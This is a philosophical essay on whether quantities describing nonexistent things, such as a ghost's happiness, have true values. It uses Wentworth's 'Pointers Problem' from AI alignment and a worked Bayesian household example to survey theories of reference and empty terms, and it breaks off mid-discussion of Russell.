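# Whether Things That Do Not Exist Can Have True Values: Latent Variables, Reference and Utility

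## The question and a worked example

A latent variable is a quantity in a model that someone infers from observations but never observes directly. A doctor infers how much pain a patient is in from what the patient says and does, and a teacher infers a pupil's ability from test answers. People also care about such quantities. Parents want their child to be happy, and the child's smile matters to them largely as a sign of happiness. Some things that people have inferred and cared about in this way, such as ghosts, probably do not exist. A variable's true value is the value it actually has, as opposed to anyone's estimate of it. The question is whether a quantity like "the happiness of ghosts" has a true value if ghosts do not exist, and whether anything that depends on that quantity does, such as how well a person's wishes have been satisfied.

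The question in this form comes from Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020), an essay on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want. Suppose a person values the happiness of ghosts. They want the ghosts to be happy, and merely believing it would not be enough. If there are no ghosts, what would count as success?

Wentworth reaches this odd case from ordinary ones. He values the happiness of people he will never meet, so his values cannot depend only on what he sees and hears. More observations of the same sort would not be enough, because a person who is smiling may not be happy. He also does not care about the world at the level of molecules. People had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields, and those values concerned people, trees and other large objects. The inputs to a person's values therefore seem to be the objects in that person's own model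 of the world. Every such model has an ontology, the kinds of things and states that exist according to the model, and the ontology can be wrong. This creates a tension, because a person's values are supposed to concern the actual state of the world, yet the objects they concern may not exist in it.

Wentworth makes the conflict exact by replacing the person with an idealised agent from decision theory. The agent has a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes to represent how much the agent prefers them. It does not know which outcome an act will produce, so it ranks acts by expected utility, the probability-weighted average utility of an act's possible outcomes. Most of the variables in the agent's model are latent, and the utility function takes those variables as its inputs. The agent calculates only the expected utility and may never learn the actual utility, even in hindsight.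 In Wentworth's everyday examples, someone may hope that a friend who went missing ten years ago is living happily and never find out, or pay to have a name etched on a plaque aboard a spacecraft that leaves the solar system and never hear that a technician removed the plaque before launch.

In those two cases, whether the friend is happy and whether the plaque is aboard are facts, though nobody will learn them. With ghosts, there may be no fact to learn. Wentworth writes that it is unclear whether any "true" utility exists in a meaningful sense, since the agent's latent variables may not correspond to anything physical. Earlier in the same essay he makes the stronger claim that talking about his values "actually being satisfied" is a type error, the programmer's term for applying an operation to the wrong kind of object, such as dividing a word by a number. On this view, values have their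 meaning inside a person's model, but satisfaction occurs, if at all, outside it.

If the strong claim held for every value, it would apply to the missing friend as well as the ghost, but Wentworth does not take it that far. He thinks the concept of a tree points to a pattern that recurs all over the Earth and that an alien with a very different model could also find, while the concepts of a ghost and a perpetual motion machine probably point to nothing. The weaker claim, that whether a true utility exists depends on whether the latent variable corresponds to anything, is therefore safer. He has since softened his position in another way. In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* (2024), he and David Lorell argue that people can hold beliefs and make discoveries about a thing with no physical referent, so long as the concept helps them predict or compress what they observe.

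### The household example

A family believes that a ghost lives in their house. Each night the ghost is either happy or unhappy, and its mood one night doesn't affect its mood the next. Nobody sees the ghost, so the family judges its mood by whether the night is quiet or full of knocks. Before each night, the family assigns a probability of 0.5 to the ghost being happy. A night is quiet with probability 0.8 if the ghost is happy and 0.2 if it is unhappy. The family values a night with a happy ghost at 10 and a night with an unhappy one at 0.

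After a quiet night, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the ghost was happy:

P(happy | quiet) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8

The expected utility of the night is then 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. After a night of knocks, the probability falls to 0.2 and the expected utility to 2. The expected utility is 5 before the family has heard anything.

What is the 8 an estimate of? If the ghost were a human lodger, the lodger would be either happy or unhappy on any given night, so the night's true utility would be either 10 or 0. The family's 8 would be a weighted average of those two values, and if the model were right, the utilities of many quiet nights would average about 8. But since the ghost does not exist, it is unclear whether either 10 or 0 is the true utility, and hard to say what the 8 is an average of.

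The family's own calculations show that the 8 is not just a roundabout score for a quiet night. Suppose they line the walls with felt so that no knock can reach them. Every night is now quiet whatever the ghost's mood, so quiet is no longer evidence of that mood. The probability of a happy ghost returns to 0.5 and the expected utility to 5. If a visitor lined the walls in secret, the family would keep scoring every night at 8 and would feel cheated when they found out. They have always meant the score to measure something other than the noise. Wentworth makes the same point about estimates in general, but adds that an estimate can be wrong only if there is a real value for it to differ from.

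The family can still make choices. If they believe that a candle in the window raises the ghost's chance of being happy from 0.5 to 0.6, the candle is worth 1 to them, and they can compare that with its price. Decisions depend on differences in expected utility, but the family would need a true utility to judge whether the candle did any good.

People often respond that if there are no ghosts, then no ghost is unhappy and the family can stop worrying. Abram Demski, who takes up Wentworth's question in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), agrees as long as the believer already has settled views about a world without ghosts. The problem is harder when the believer's moral views depend on ghosts. Demski imagines people who explain honesty, diligence and the wrongness of killing relatives by what would please the ghosts of their ancestors, and who would not trust their own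 first reaction to learning that there are none. The family has a smaller version of this problem. Its utility function has a value for a happy ghost and a value for an unhappy one, but concluding that it can stop worrying requires a third value, for a house with no ghost, which the family has never chosen.

The story so far leaves open what really happens in the house. It helps to distinguish two versions of the facts, neither of which includes a ghost.

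In version A, the knocks come from the water pipes. The pipes are warm on 70% of nights. A night is quiet with probability 0.8 when they are warm and 0.2 when they are cold, so the overall chance of a quiet night is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62.

In version B, the noise has no two-state cause. It comes from settling timbers, wind and mice, and each night has the same 0.62 probability of being quiet.

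The family's model predicts quiet on half of all nights, but over a thousand nights they would notice about 620 quiet ones instead of 500. The natural fix is to decide that the ghost is more cheerful than they had thought and raise the prior probability of a happy ghost to 0.7. The model then predicts a quiet night with probability 0.62, exactly the observed rate. After a quiet night, the probability of a happy ghost becomes 0.56 / 0.62, or about 0.90, and the expected utility becomes about 9.0.

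The repaired model fits the record perfectly in both versions. In version A, it is also right about something in the house, because every night the family's probability that the ghost is happy equals the correct probability that the pipes are warm. In version B, the same 0.90 is not the probability of anything in the house. A longer record of quiet and noisy nights would not help the family tell which version they live in, because both versions produce such records with the same probabilities. Somebody would have to open up a wall to find out. Even in version A, it is doubtful that the family has found what it was looking for, since it cared about the happiness of a ghost and never about the pipes.

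### Three ways a true value can be missing

Measurement scientists have defined true values for quantities such as length and mass, and their definitions show how the ghost's happiness can fail to have one. The international vocabulary of metrology, published by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), defines a *quantity* as a property of a phenomenon, body or substance, with a magnitude that can be expressed as a number and a reference, such as a unit. Each of its examples of a *quantity value* belongs to a particular thing, such as 5.34 metres for the length of a given rod or 152 grams for the mass of a given body. It defines a *true quantity value* as a value consistent with the definition of the quantity.

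A variable most plainly lacks a true value when the thing it is supposed to describe does not exist. If there is no rod, there is no length to measure incorrectly. Statistical models of people similarly assume that the object being measured exists. Bollen (2002), in *Latent Variables in Psychology and the Social Sciences*, starts from objects of study, usually individuals or groups, and treats the variables in a model as representing their properties. A sceptic may doubt that self-esteem is a real property, but the person who fills in the questionnaire exists. In the household example there is no such object, and defining "happy" more precisely will not supply one.

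The ghost's mood is latent, but this does not count against it. Bollen calls a variable latent when a sample contains no values of it for at least some cases, and points out that temperature could count as latent until there were accurate thermometers. He also notes that people have explained events by unobserved causes for at least as long as religion has existed. Scientific uses differ, he says, because researchers design studies that could refute their hypotheses about the latent variable. He takes no side on whether latent variables are real or hypothetical, and suspects that the question may have no answer.

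Even if the ghost exists, its happiness could lack a true value, because happiness may not be one magnitude. The OECD (2025), in its guidelines for official surveys of well-being, distinguishes how people judge their lives on reflection, the feelings they have, and their sense of worth, meaning and purpose. A ghost might be content with its afterlife on the whole and irritable tonight. The family's model includes only a single mood with two settings, and neither setting alone would describe this ghost. Demski gives the example of depression, which people talk about as though one hidden variable produced the symptoms. Demski reports that many psychologists instead think of it as a set of phenomena that reinforce one another. The patient and the suffering are real, but there may be no quantity of depression behind them. A clinic can still add up the symptoms into a score, but somebody has to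 choose the weights, and another clinic could choose different ones without making a mistake. The OECD's facets don't prove that happiness is in the same position, since they could have a common source, but they are a reason to expect a justification from anyone who assumes a single scale.

The remaining failure is that several things fit the description equally well. Metrologists face this problem even with solid objects. JCGM describes one approach on which a quantity has a single true value that nobody can know in practice, and another on which no definition is detailed enough to single out one value, so a set of values counts as true. For example, people are slightly taller in the morning than in the evening, and "height" does not specify a time of day. For most purposes the spread is too small to matter, and JCGM then allows talk of an "essentially unique" true value. Some approaches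 drop the concept of a true value and check only whether measurement results are compatible with one another.

The possible values of the ghost's mood are spread more widely. Say that the family, pressed to define it, settles on "whatever makes the nights quiet". In version A the warmth of the pipes fits that definition, and perhaps the boiler's being on and the neighbour's being at home and running hot water do too. These usually go together, but on a night when the boiler has just shut down the pipes are still warm, so one candidate puts the ghost's happiness at 10 and another puts it at 0. A tighter definition would remove the ambiguity, but the family's earlier use of the word gives them no basis for choosing one.

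This is different from a shortage of evidence, which the household also has. Statisticians call a model unidentified when different sets of numbers in it fit the data equally well. Bollen points out that researchers could not then tell the false sets from the true ones even with data on the whole population. The repaired ghost model had a prior of 0.7 and chances of quiet of 0.8 and 0.2. A prior of 0.5 with chances of 0.9 and 0.34 also predicts quiet on 62% of nights, but it gives an expected utility after a quiet night of about 7.3 instead of 9.0. In version A, if the mood stands for the warmth of the pipes, a plumber with a thermometer could show that the first set is correct. In version B, no inspection could favour either set, because neither describes anything in the house.

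### The order of the decisions

Interpreting the family's 8 requires several decisions, and the later ones depend on the earlier ones. The first is whether the word "ghost", as this family uses it, refers to anything, even the pipes. If it does not, sentences about the ghost's mood might be false, neither true nor false, or true only within the family's story or model. The next decision concerns latent variables in general. It involves judging whether a model's good fit is a reason to believe in something behind it, and how much of the apparent answer comes from mathematics that would return a number for any house. The last decisions concern the utility function. The family has to assign a utility to a house without a ghost, translate its preferences into a model that contains pipes, and decide what to value now if nothing in the better model corresponds to what it valued before. A helper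 who does not share the family's model would have to make these decisions on the family's behalf, which is why Wentworth asked the question.

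## Deciding whether the concept refers to anything

Reference is the relation between a word or concept and the thing in the world it picks out, and an empty term picks out nothing. In version A of the household example, the family has talked about "the ghost" for years, but no dead person is in the house and the water pipes make the knocks. Whether the ghost's happiness has a true value depends first on whether "the ghost" is an empty term or an odd name for the pipes. Philosophers disagree about how to tell. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Names* describes a dispute over whether names have meanings or refer to things directly. Those who think names have meanings look for something that fits what the family believes about the ghost, while their opponents look for whatever the family's use of the word originated from.

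### Fit and origin

On description theories, a term refers to whatever fits the descriptions that speakers associate with it. In his 1973 lecture *Vacuous Names and Fictional Entities*, Kripke credits the classical version to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell. On this version, "Napoleon" means the man who had most of the properties commonly attributed to Napoleon, such as being Emperor of the French and losing at Waterloo. If nobody fits, or several people fit equally well, the name is empty.

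The family would say that their ghost is in the house, makes the knocks, is in one of two conditions each night, has feelings, and once died. The pipes fit the first three descriptions but not the last two. Whether three out of five is enough for "the ghost" to refer to the pipes depends on how much each description counts, which description theories don't specify. A family that mainly wanted to explain the noise could reasonably say that the ghost had turned out to be the pipes, while one that mainly wanted company could just as reasonably say that there was no ghost.

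Kripke argues that fitting the description associated with a name is neither necessary nor sufficient for being the thing it refers to. The biblical scholar Martin Noth believed that Moses was a real man who had nothing to do with the exodus from Egypt or with most of the famous deeds in the story. If Noth is right, hardly anything people say about Moses is true of him, yet they are still talking about him. Conversely, a Victorian detective who by coincidence did everything in the Sherlock Holmes stories would not be Holmes if Conan Doyle had never heard of him.

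Kripke proposes that a name's reference depends on a chain of communication. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (1998), such causal or historical theories hold that reference begins with a dubbing, when somebody gives a thing its name. Other people then pick up the name, each intending to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Without that intention the chain breaks. Bianchi and Bonanini (2014), in *Is there room for reference borrowing in Donnellan's historical explanation theory?*, repeat Kripke's example of someone who names a pet aardvark after Napoleon. The pet's name has a causal connection to the Emperor but does not refer to him.

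The household story does not yet include a dubbing, and what the name "the ghost" refers to, if anything, depends on how it was first given. Perhaps the grandmother heard knocking on her first night and said, "Let's call whatever is making that noise the ghost." The name then refers to the pipes, even when it is used by grandchildren who have since added stories about the ghost's death and temper. Or perhaps she made up the ghost to keep children out of the cellar, and the family only later connected it with the noise. The chain then ends in her invention, and the name is empty. She might also have named the ghost after a previous owner who died in the house. That chain leads to a real man, but he is dead, so he has no mood tonight. Kripke says of a similar case, Santa Claus and Saint Nicholas, that it is a delicate matter to distinguish a myth that has grown out of a real person from false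 beliefs about him.

One word in the dubbing can change what the name refers to. If the grandmother said "whoever is making that noise" rather than "whatever is making that noise", the name cannot refer to the pipes. Gareth Evans imagined people introducing the name "Julius" for whoever invented the zip. Sainsbury points out that a committee might have invented the zip, or the zip might have been a natural phenomenon, and "Julius" would then have no bearer but still be intelligible. A causal-historical theory therefore does not eliminate descriptions altogether, because the person doing the dubbing may use one, and it may fit nothing.

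Tracing a word back to something real does not always show that its later users were right about what exists. Kripke discusses "Moloch", which readers of the Bible have taken to be the name of a god to whom people sacrificed children. Some scholars held that the word originally meant a type of sacrifice. Kripke concludes from their theory that there was no such god, rather than that the god existed and was a ritual. By the same reasoning, if we found the pipes at the start of the family's chain, we could conclude that there was no ghost and that the family had misunderstood a word for the noise in the walls.

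### Could there have been a ghost?

"Ghost" is also a word for a kind of being, and Kripke makes a stronger claim about words for mythical kinds. He holds that no one can intelligibly say that there are no unicorns but there could have been, which is what most people would say.

Kripke begins with real animals. "Tiger" does not mean any animal with a tiger's colour and stripes, since an animal that looked like a tiger but was a reptile inside would not be one. People can refer to tigers without knowing their internal structure because tigers exist and people have been in contact with them. Biologists can investigate that structure later. "Unicorn" is supposed to name a species in the same way, and the myth could even have included "fool's unicorns", which looked like unicorns but had different insides. However, the myth describes only a unicorn's outward appearance. If a possible world contained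 two very different species that both matched the myth perfectly, nothing in the myth or its history would determine which of them were the unicorns. Kripke concludes that no one can say of any possible animal that it would have been a unicorn.

He separates this from a claim about the actual world. If explorers found animals that matched the myth exactly, that alone would not show that unicorns exist, because the match might be a coincidence. The myth would also have to be about those animals, through some historical connection. He allows an exception for a myth that specifies the internal structure of a species and its place on the evolutionary tree.

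Ghost stories contain no such specification. If Kripke's argument carries over, there is no possible night on which a ghost is happy, and the family's utility function assigns its 10 to an outcome that nobody can describe. The family would then lack both a true value in the actual house and an account of what a true value of 10 would have required.

The unicorn argument probably does not carry over completely to ghosts, though, because it applies to words for natural kinds with a hidden nature, and most families have no theory of the hidden nature of ghosts. "Ghost" may be more like "widow" than "tiger". "Widow" applies to anyone who meets a condition, whatever they are made of. Kripke allows something similar for "God", which he is inclined to treat as a name but which could be short for "the unique divine being". If a ghost is just a person who has died and still feels and acts, the family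 can describe the outcome it wanted, and two very different sorts of surviving dead would both be ghosts.

### When the history ends in a block

Keith Donnellan attacked description theories at about the same time as Kripke, and readers often treat their views as one. In *Speaking of nothing* (1974), Donnellan applied his theory to apparent reference to things that do not exist. As Bianchi and Bonanini explain his theory, the referent is the individual that enters into the historically correct explanation of whom the speaker meant to say something about. An observer who knew all of history could trace a remark about Socrates to a translation, then to Plato's dialogues, and then to the man on whom Plato modelled the character.

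Sometimes the history of a name's use leads back to an event that rules out a referent. A child says that Santa Claus will come tonight because her parents told her a story, and the story does not trace back to any individual she could be talking about. Donnellan calls such an ending a block. On his account, it is true that Santa Claus does not exist if and only if the history of people's uses of the name ends in a block. This test does not depend on how Santa Claus is described, so the block would remain even if a bearded man with a sleigh lived at the North Pole.

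Bianchi and Bonanini argue that Donnellan and Kripke appealed to different histories. Kripke traces the name from speaker to speaker, while Donnellan traces how the present speaker came to have something in mind, which can change from one sentence to the next. In Donnellan's example, a student at a party meets a man whom he wrongly believes to be the philosopher J. L. Aston-Martin. When the student later boasts that he met Aston-Martin, he refers to the philosopher, but when he adds that somebody tripped over Aston-Martin's feet, he refers to the man at the party.

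The family's talk about the ghost may divide in the same way. "The ghost kept me awake from two until four" comes from a night of listening to the pipes, and an observer who knew the whole history could say that the pipes kept the speaker awake. "The ghost misses her children" comes from a story that somebody made up, so its history ends in a block. On Kripke's picture, both remarks inherit the same referent, or none, from a single dubbing. Donnellan's picture suits the family's talk better, but it means "does the ghost exist?" may have no single answer until someone specifies which remark they are asking about. The remarks that matter to the family's utility function are those about the ghost's feelings, and their histories are the most likely to end in a block.

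### Lewis's method

Lewis's *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970) gives a description theory for the terms that scientists introduce along with a new theory. Lewis divides the theory's vocabulary into these new terms and the terms that people already understood, which need not be about observations. He then asks whether the world contains things that do what the theory says the new terms' referents do.

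*Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (Lewis, 1972) illustrates the method with a detective who gathers everyone in the drawing room and says that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body, that Y set a time bomb in the attic, that X met Z in the billiard room, and so on. Nobody has heard the names X, Y and Z before, and the story is the only clue to what they mean. If the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard in those roles, and of no other three people, then X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard.

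The family's repaired model can go through the same steps. The first is to write it down as one long statement:

*The ghost is in the house and makes the knocks. Each night it is either happy or unhappy, and it is happy on 70% of nights. A night is quiet with probability 0.8 if the ghost is happy and 0.2 if it is unhappy.*

The next step is to replace the new terms with variables. If "the ghost", "happy" and "unhappy" all count as new, this produces a formula T[x, y, z]: x is in the house and makes the knocks, each night x is in exactly one of the states y and z, it is in y on 70% of nights, and so on. The claim that something satisfies the formula is the theory's Ramsey sentence, after the philosopher Frank Ramsey:

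∃x ∃y ∃z T[x, y, z]

Lewis calls any set of things that satisfies the formula a realization of the theory. If there is exactly one realization, the new terms name its members in order. If there is none, he says, the terms name nothing.

In version A, the pipes, their warmth and their coldness together satisfy the formula. If nothing else does, then the ghost is the pipes and its happiness is their warmth. Lewis insists that this conclusion is a deduction rather than a further choice. Someone who accepts that "the ghost" names whatever plays this role, and then learns from a plumber that the pipes play it, must conclude that the ghost is the pipes.

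If we add "and is a dead person" to the statement, nothing in the house satisfies the resulting formula, whereas "the cause of the knocks" alone picks out the pipes. The house and the record of nights are the same in both cases. The method therefore gives a definite result only after someone has decided which of the family's beliefs belong in the definition.

The choice of which words count as new matters just as much. "Happy" is an old word, which the family already applied to one another, and Lewis holds the meanings of old words fixed. If only "the ghost" is new, whatever satisfies the formula must be happy on 70% of nights in the ordinary sense, and pipes are never happy. Lewis's own account of mental states would not support identifying the ghost's happiness with warmth in the pipes either. He defines a mental state as whatever occupies a causal role that common sense describes, which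 connects it to what a creature senses, what it does and its other mental states. Warmth in a pipe occupies almost none of the role of happiness. So even someone who concludes that "the ghost" refers to the pipes can deny that the ghost's happiness has a true value.

Lewis treats a theory with several realizations as he treats a theory with none. He compares the terms of the first to "the moon of Mars", which names nothing because Mars has two moons, and the terms of the second to "the moon of Venus", which names nothing because Venus has none. Rudolf Carnap, whose proposal Lewis was revising, had allowed the terms to name the members of one of several realizations without settling which. Lewis replied that scientists hope for a single realization and would call the theory false if they found two. In version B, where timbers, wind and mice all make noise, "the cause of the knocks" is like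 "the moon of Mars". The family could guard against several realizations by adding details, but each detail raises the risk that nothing satisfies the whole description. *How to Define Theoretical Terms* makes this point about scientific theories in general.

Few theories are exactly right, so Lewis also allows near-realizations. If the detective says that Y went to the attic at 11:17 and it was really 11:37, the names still refer to the three conspirators. Terms name the members of the nearest realization if it is near enough and no other is equally near. Lewis thinks nearness is easy to understand but admits that it is hard to analyse. He gives no measure for deciding whether the pipes are near enough to a dead person with feelings.

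Near-realization also matters when people revise a theory. The family first thought that the ghost was happy on half of all nights, then raised the figure to 70%. If the current theory defines "ghost", the word changed its meaning when they changed the number, and relatives who preferred 65% would be talking about something else. If the original theory still defines it, the pipes were never an exact realization, but they can be a near one. Lewis leaves the choice open, though he notes that if the original theory defines the term, a historian of physics would, surprisingly, know more than a working physicist about what "electron" means.

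A similar worry applies to every name introduced with a description. Speaks (2008), in *Things a Millian can say about empty names*, suggests treating "Vulcan", the name of a planet that astronomers once posited to explain irregularities in Mercury's orbit, as such a name. Drawing partly on Robin Jeshion, he then objects that people can understand a name without knowing how it was introduced, so it is odd to suppose that their beliefs contain the introducing description. The family's youngest child may never have heard about the knocks and may know only that the ghost is somebody who is sometimes sad, yet Lewis's method could treat her belief in the ghost as a belief in pipes.

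### Phlogiston and mass

Chemists in the eighteenth century held that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. Lewis uses the phlogiston theory as his example of one that comes nowhere near being realized, so "phlogiston" refers to nothing. The related term "dephlogisticated air" is harder to classify. In 1774 Joseph Priestley collected oxygen by heating a red oxide of mercury, and he later breathed it and reported how light his chest felt. He took the gas to be air without its phlogiston, which would explain why things burned so well in it.

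Philip Kitcher argued in *Theories, Theorists and Theoretical Change* (1978) that different uses of "dephlogisticated air" refer differently. When Priestley meant whatever is left after phlogiston leaves the air, he referred to nothing. When he meant the gas he had made and breathed, he referred to oxygen, and much of what he said about it was true. Kitcher determines the referent of each use by what best explains why the speaker said it, much as Donnellan does with names. This treats Priestley fairly, since he made real discoveries using a term whose official definition fitted nothing. It gives less comfort to the family, who wanted somebody to be happy, whereas Priestley wanted to know about the gas in his vessel, and that gas was oxygen.

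The trouble with Newton's word "mass" is that two quantities fit it. In Newtonian physics, a body's momentum is its mass times its velocity, and its mass is the same for every observer. No quantity in relativity satisfies both statements. If *m* is the mass of a body as measured at rest, *v* its speed and *c* the speed of light, then its momentum is *Mv*, where

M = m / √(1 − v²/c²)

The relativistic mass *M* satisfies the statement about momentum but varies with the observer. The rest mass *m* is the same for all observers but does not give the right momentum. For a body with a rest mass of 1 kilogram moving at 60% of the speed of light, *M* is 1.25 kilograms. At the Earth's orbital speed, the two differ by about five parts in a billion, so nobody in Newton's time had reason to distinguish them.

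Hartry Field concluded in *Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference* (1973) that Newton's word "mass" partially referred to both rest mass and relativistic mass, and fully referred to neither. A sentence of Newton's is true if it is true on both readings, false if it is false on both, and otherwise neither. By Lewis's rule, two equally near realizations would make "mass" an empty term, which seems far too strict, given that people used the word to predict eclipses. Field's treatment is more plausible here, and it also suits the household example. If "the ghost's good mood" could stand equally well for the warmth of the pipes or for the boiler's being on, a claim about the mood would be true on nights when both hold, and would lack a truth value when the boiler has just shut down and the pipes are still warm. But partial reference needs candidates that fill most of the concept's role,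 and version B has none.

### Successful theories with empty terms

In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981), Larry Laudan argues that a theory's success does not show that its central terms refer to anything. If he is right, the family's model can predict quiet nights well without "the ghost" referring to something. Scientific realists had argued that the success of a mature theory would be a miracle if its central terms did not refer. Laudan replied with a list of theories that were successful in their day but whose central terms, according to current science, refer to nothing. His examples included the theories of phlogiston, caloric (a supposed fluid of heat) and the ether through which light waves were thought to travel.

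Some realists answered by making reference easier to achieve. Clyde Hardin and Alexander Rosenberg suggested in 1982 that "ether" had referred to the electromagnetic field, because the field does what physicists wanted the ether to do. Laudan objected that a theory could then refer successfully while being wrong about almost everything it claimed. On those terms, Aristotle was talking about gravity when he explained the fall of stones by their natural place. Identifying the ghost with the pipes is open to the same objection. It gives "the ghost" a referent by discarding nearly everything the family believed, so the success of the reference is poor evidence that the family had discovered anything.

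Other realists gave up the claim that the terms refer and looked for something else that survived changes of theory. John Worrall pointed out that Augustin Fresnel's equations for light carried over into James Clerk Maxwell's theory although the ether did not, and argued that science gets the mathematical structure right. Newman (2005), in *Ramsey Sentence Realism as an Answer to the Pessimistic Meta-Induction*, finds five serious problems in Worrall's account and credits Pierre Cruse and David Papineau with a rival version that solves them. On their view, a realist should believe a theory's Ramsey sentence, which is only the claim that something plays the roles the theory describes, and need not settle whether the old terms refer.

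This reply is the most useful one for version A. It lets someone say, without using the word "ghost", that the family was right that a two-state cause produced the knocks but wrong about what it was. In version B the repaired model also fits the record, but no two-state cause exists, so a model's success alone is not enough to show that there is one.

### Too many referents

Hilary Putnam argued in the 1970s that a theory's fit with the world can never determine what its words refer to, because a theory that fits the world at all fits it in many ways. His argument starts with an ideal theory, which is consistent and correct in all its predictions. By a theorem of logic, if the theory has any infinite model, it has models of every infinite size, so it has one with as many members as the world has things. We can pair those members one to one with the things in the world, and let each word apply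 to the things paired with the members it applies to in the model. Every sentence of the theory then comes out true. A different pairing would work as well, with "cat" applying to different things.

Version B of the household, in which the noise has no two-state cause, provides a small finite example. Suppose 620 of 1,000 recorded nights were quiet. We can call any 560 of the quiet nights and any 140 of the noisy ones "happy". Then 70% of the nights are happy, 80% of the happy nights are quiet, and 20% of the remaining 300 are quiet, which are exactly the family's numbers. There are more than 10¹⁹⁰ ways to choose such a set. If "happy" may stand for any set of nights, each of these choices makes the statistical part of the family's theory true, even though there is no two-state cause.

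*How to Define Theoretical Terms* already contains part of an answer to Putnam's argument. The logician John Winnie had announced a proof that no scientific theory can have a unique realization, and Lewis replied that the proof works by letting old words such as "is bigger than" apply differently to unobserved things. If those words keep their ordinary meanings, most rival realizations disappear. The family's theory uses the old word "makes", as in "makes the knocks", which rules out an arbitrary set of nights because such a set does not make a noise. Putnam would not accept this, because he applies his argument to every word, including "makes" and "causes". Adding sentences about causation to fix the meaning of "causes" would give him more sentences to reinterpret, which he called "just more theory".

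Lewis further replied in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) that some candidates for reference are more natural than others, in that their members resemble one another and do not merely belong to the same arbitrary list. A word refers to the most natural candidate that fits its use well. Lewis stressed that this is a constraint on which interpretations are correct, not another sentence in the theory, so Putnam cannot reinterpret it away. The warmth of pipes is far more natural than a list of 700 nights, so the reply gives the expected result in version A. However, it requires the world to have objective degrees of naturalness, which Putnam did not accept.

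Naturalness helps the family choose among candidates that fit, but it does not settle how closely a candidate must fit. The pipes are the most natural thing in the house that behaves like the ghost, but they may still not be enough like a ghost for the word to refer to them. *The Pointers Problem* raises the questions of when a latent variable corresponds to something in the world and what it then corresponds to. Lewis's reply mostly helps with the second.

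### Whose judgements decide?

Philosophers usually test theories of reference against judgements about imaginary cases. In one of Kripke's cases, the only thing most people have heard about Kurt Gödel is that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, but an unknown man called Schmidt actually proved it and Gödel stole the manuscript. On a description theory, these people are talking about Schmidt when they say "Gödel". Kripke finds this plainly wrong, and many philosophers agree.

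Edouard Machery, Ron Mallon, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich tested how widely others share this judgement in *Semantics, Cross-Cultural Style* (2004). They gave English-language stories to undergraduates at Rutgers University in New Jersey and at the University of Hong Kong, and analysed answers from 31 Western and 41 Chinese participants. Two of the stories followed the Gödel case, and participants scored one point for each answer that agreed with Kripke, for a maximum of 2. The Western students averaged 1.13 and the Chinese students 0.63, a statistically significant difference. Neither average was close to 0 or 2, so answers also varied within each group.

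Two more stories were modeled on the case of Jonah, in which a legend that is true of nobody grew up around a real man. Participants were asked whether a speaker was talking about the real man or about a fictional person who does not exist. This is much closer to the question about the ghost. The groups did not differ significantly on these stories, with averages of 1.23 in New Jersey and 1.32 in Hong Kong.

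Later experimenters questioned the Gödel result. In 2010 Barry Lam reported that Cantonese speakers, when asked in Cantonese, mostly agreed with Kripke. Justin Sytsma and Jonathan Livengood argued in 2011 that the original question was ambiguous. "Who is John talking about?" can mean who John thinks he is talking about, or who he is actually talking about given what the reader knows. Clearer wording changed American participants' answers. In 2015 Sytsma, Livengood and two colleagues used the clearer wording to compare American and Japanese participants, and still found a difference. The variation is therefore probably real for Gödel cases, though its size depends on the wording and the language. There is much less evidence about names like "Jonah", and judgements about words for supposed spirits could differ from both.

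*Against Arguments from Reference* (Mallon, Machery, Nichols and Stich, 2009) recommends that philosophers stop drawing conclusions about what exists from assumed theories of reference. Philosophers often assume such a theory, use it to work out whether a term such as "belief" or "race" refers, and conclude that beliefs or races do or do not exist. To rely on this kind of argument, they need the correct theory of reference. If they choose the theory by how well it agrees with judgements about cases, and those judgements vary, they have to say whose judgements count. They could accept that different theories are correct for different people, but then two people who seem to disagree about whether something exists may only be using its name differently.

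Their critics doubt that the experiments are such strong evidence. Jonathan Ichikawa, Ishani Maitra and Brian Weatherson replied that the Gödel case is a small part of Kripke's argument against description theories. Michael Devitt argued that how people use names is better evidence than what they say about imaginary cases. These replies help defend Kripke, but the recommendation does not depend only on the experiments.

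The household example supports this directly. In version A, everyone who has seen inside the walls agrees that there are pipes and that no dead person is at work. The contents of the house are the same whichever theory of reference is correct. Kripke accepts that Moses exists if and only if the name "Moses" has a referent, but a similar equivalence for "the ghost" would not make the theory of reference decisive, because an equivalence can be used in either direction. The family can first learn that the house contains no dead person, and then decide whether it still has a use for the word.

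The family still has to say which facts its preferences concern, and it can do so without the disputed word. It might assign the 10 to a night when somebody who has died is happy, or to a night when whatever makes the knocks is in its quiet state. Suppose the family could pay a small sum to run the boiler all night and keep the pipes warm. A family with the second preference should pay it. If the family would feel it had only bought hot water, it had the first preference.

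## What is true when the term refers to nothing

Suppose the family decides that "the ghost" refers to nothing in the house, not even the pipes. It still has years of talk about the ghost, and some of that talk may be true or false all the same. Four sentences bring out most of the disagreement among philosophers and logicians about which:

- The ghost is happy.
- The ghost is not happy.
- All ghosts are happy.
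- The ghost's happiness is 7.

The last sentence needs some background. Suppose the youngest child rates the ghost's mood out of ten every morning, and rated last night's mood a 7. If the ghost's happiness has a true value on that scale, some sentence of this form must be true.

### Russell's analysis

In *On Denoting* (1905), Russell argued that a phrase like "the ghost" does not work as a name at all. "The ghost is happy" means that there is at least one ghost in the house, that there is at most one, and that everything that is a ghost in the house is happy. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these are an existence claim, a uniqueness claim and a maximality claim. If G(x) means that x is a ghost in the house and H(x) means that x is happy, the whole sentence is

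∃x (G(x) ∧ ∀y (G(y) → y = x) ∧ H(x))

There is no ghost, so the sentence is false. "The ghost's happiness is 7" is false for the same reason, and it would be false with any other number in place of 7.

"The ghost is not happy" has two readings, because "not" can apply to the whole sentence or only to "happy". Logicians call these wide and narrow scope:

- Wide: ¬∃x (G(x) ∧ ∀y (G(y) → y = x) ∧ H(x))
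- Narrow: ∃x (G(x) ∧ ∀y (G(y) → y = x) ∧ ¬H(x))

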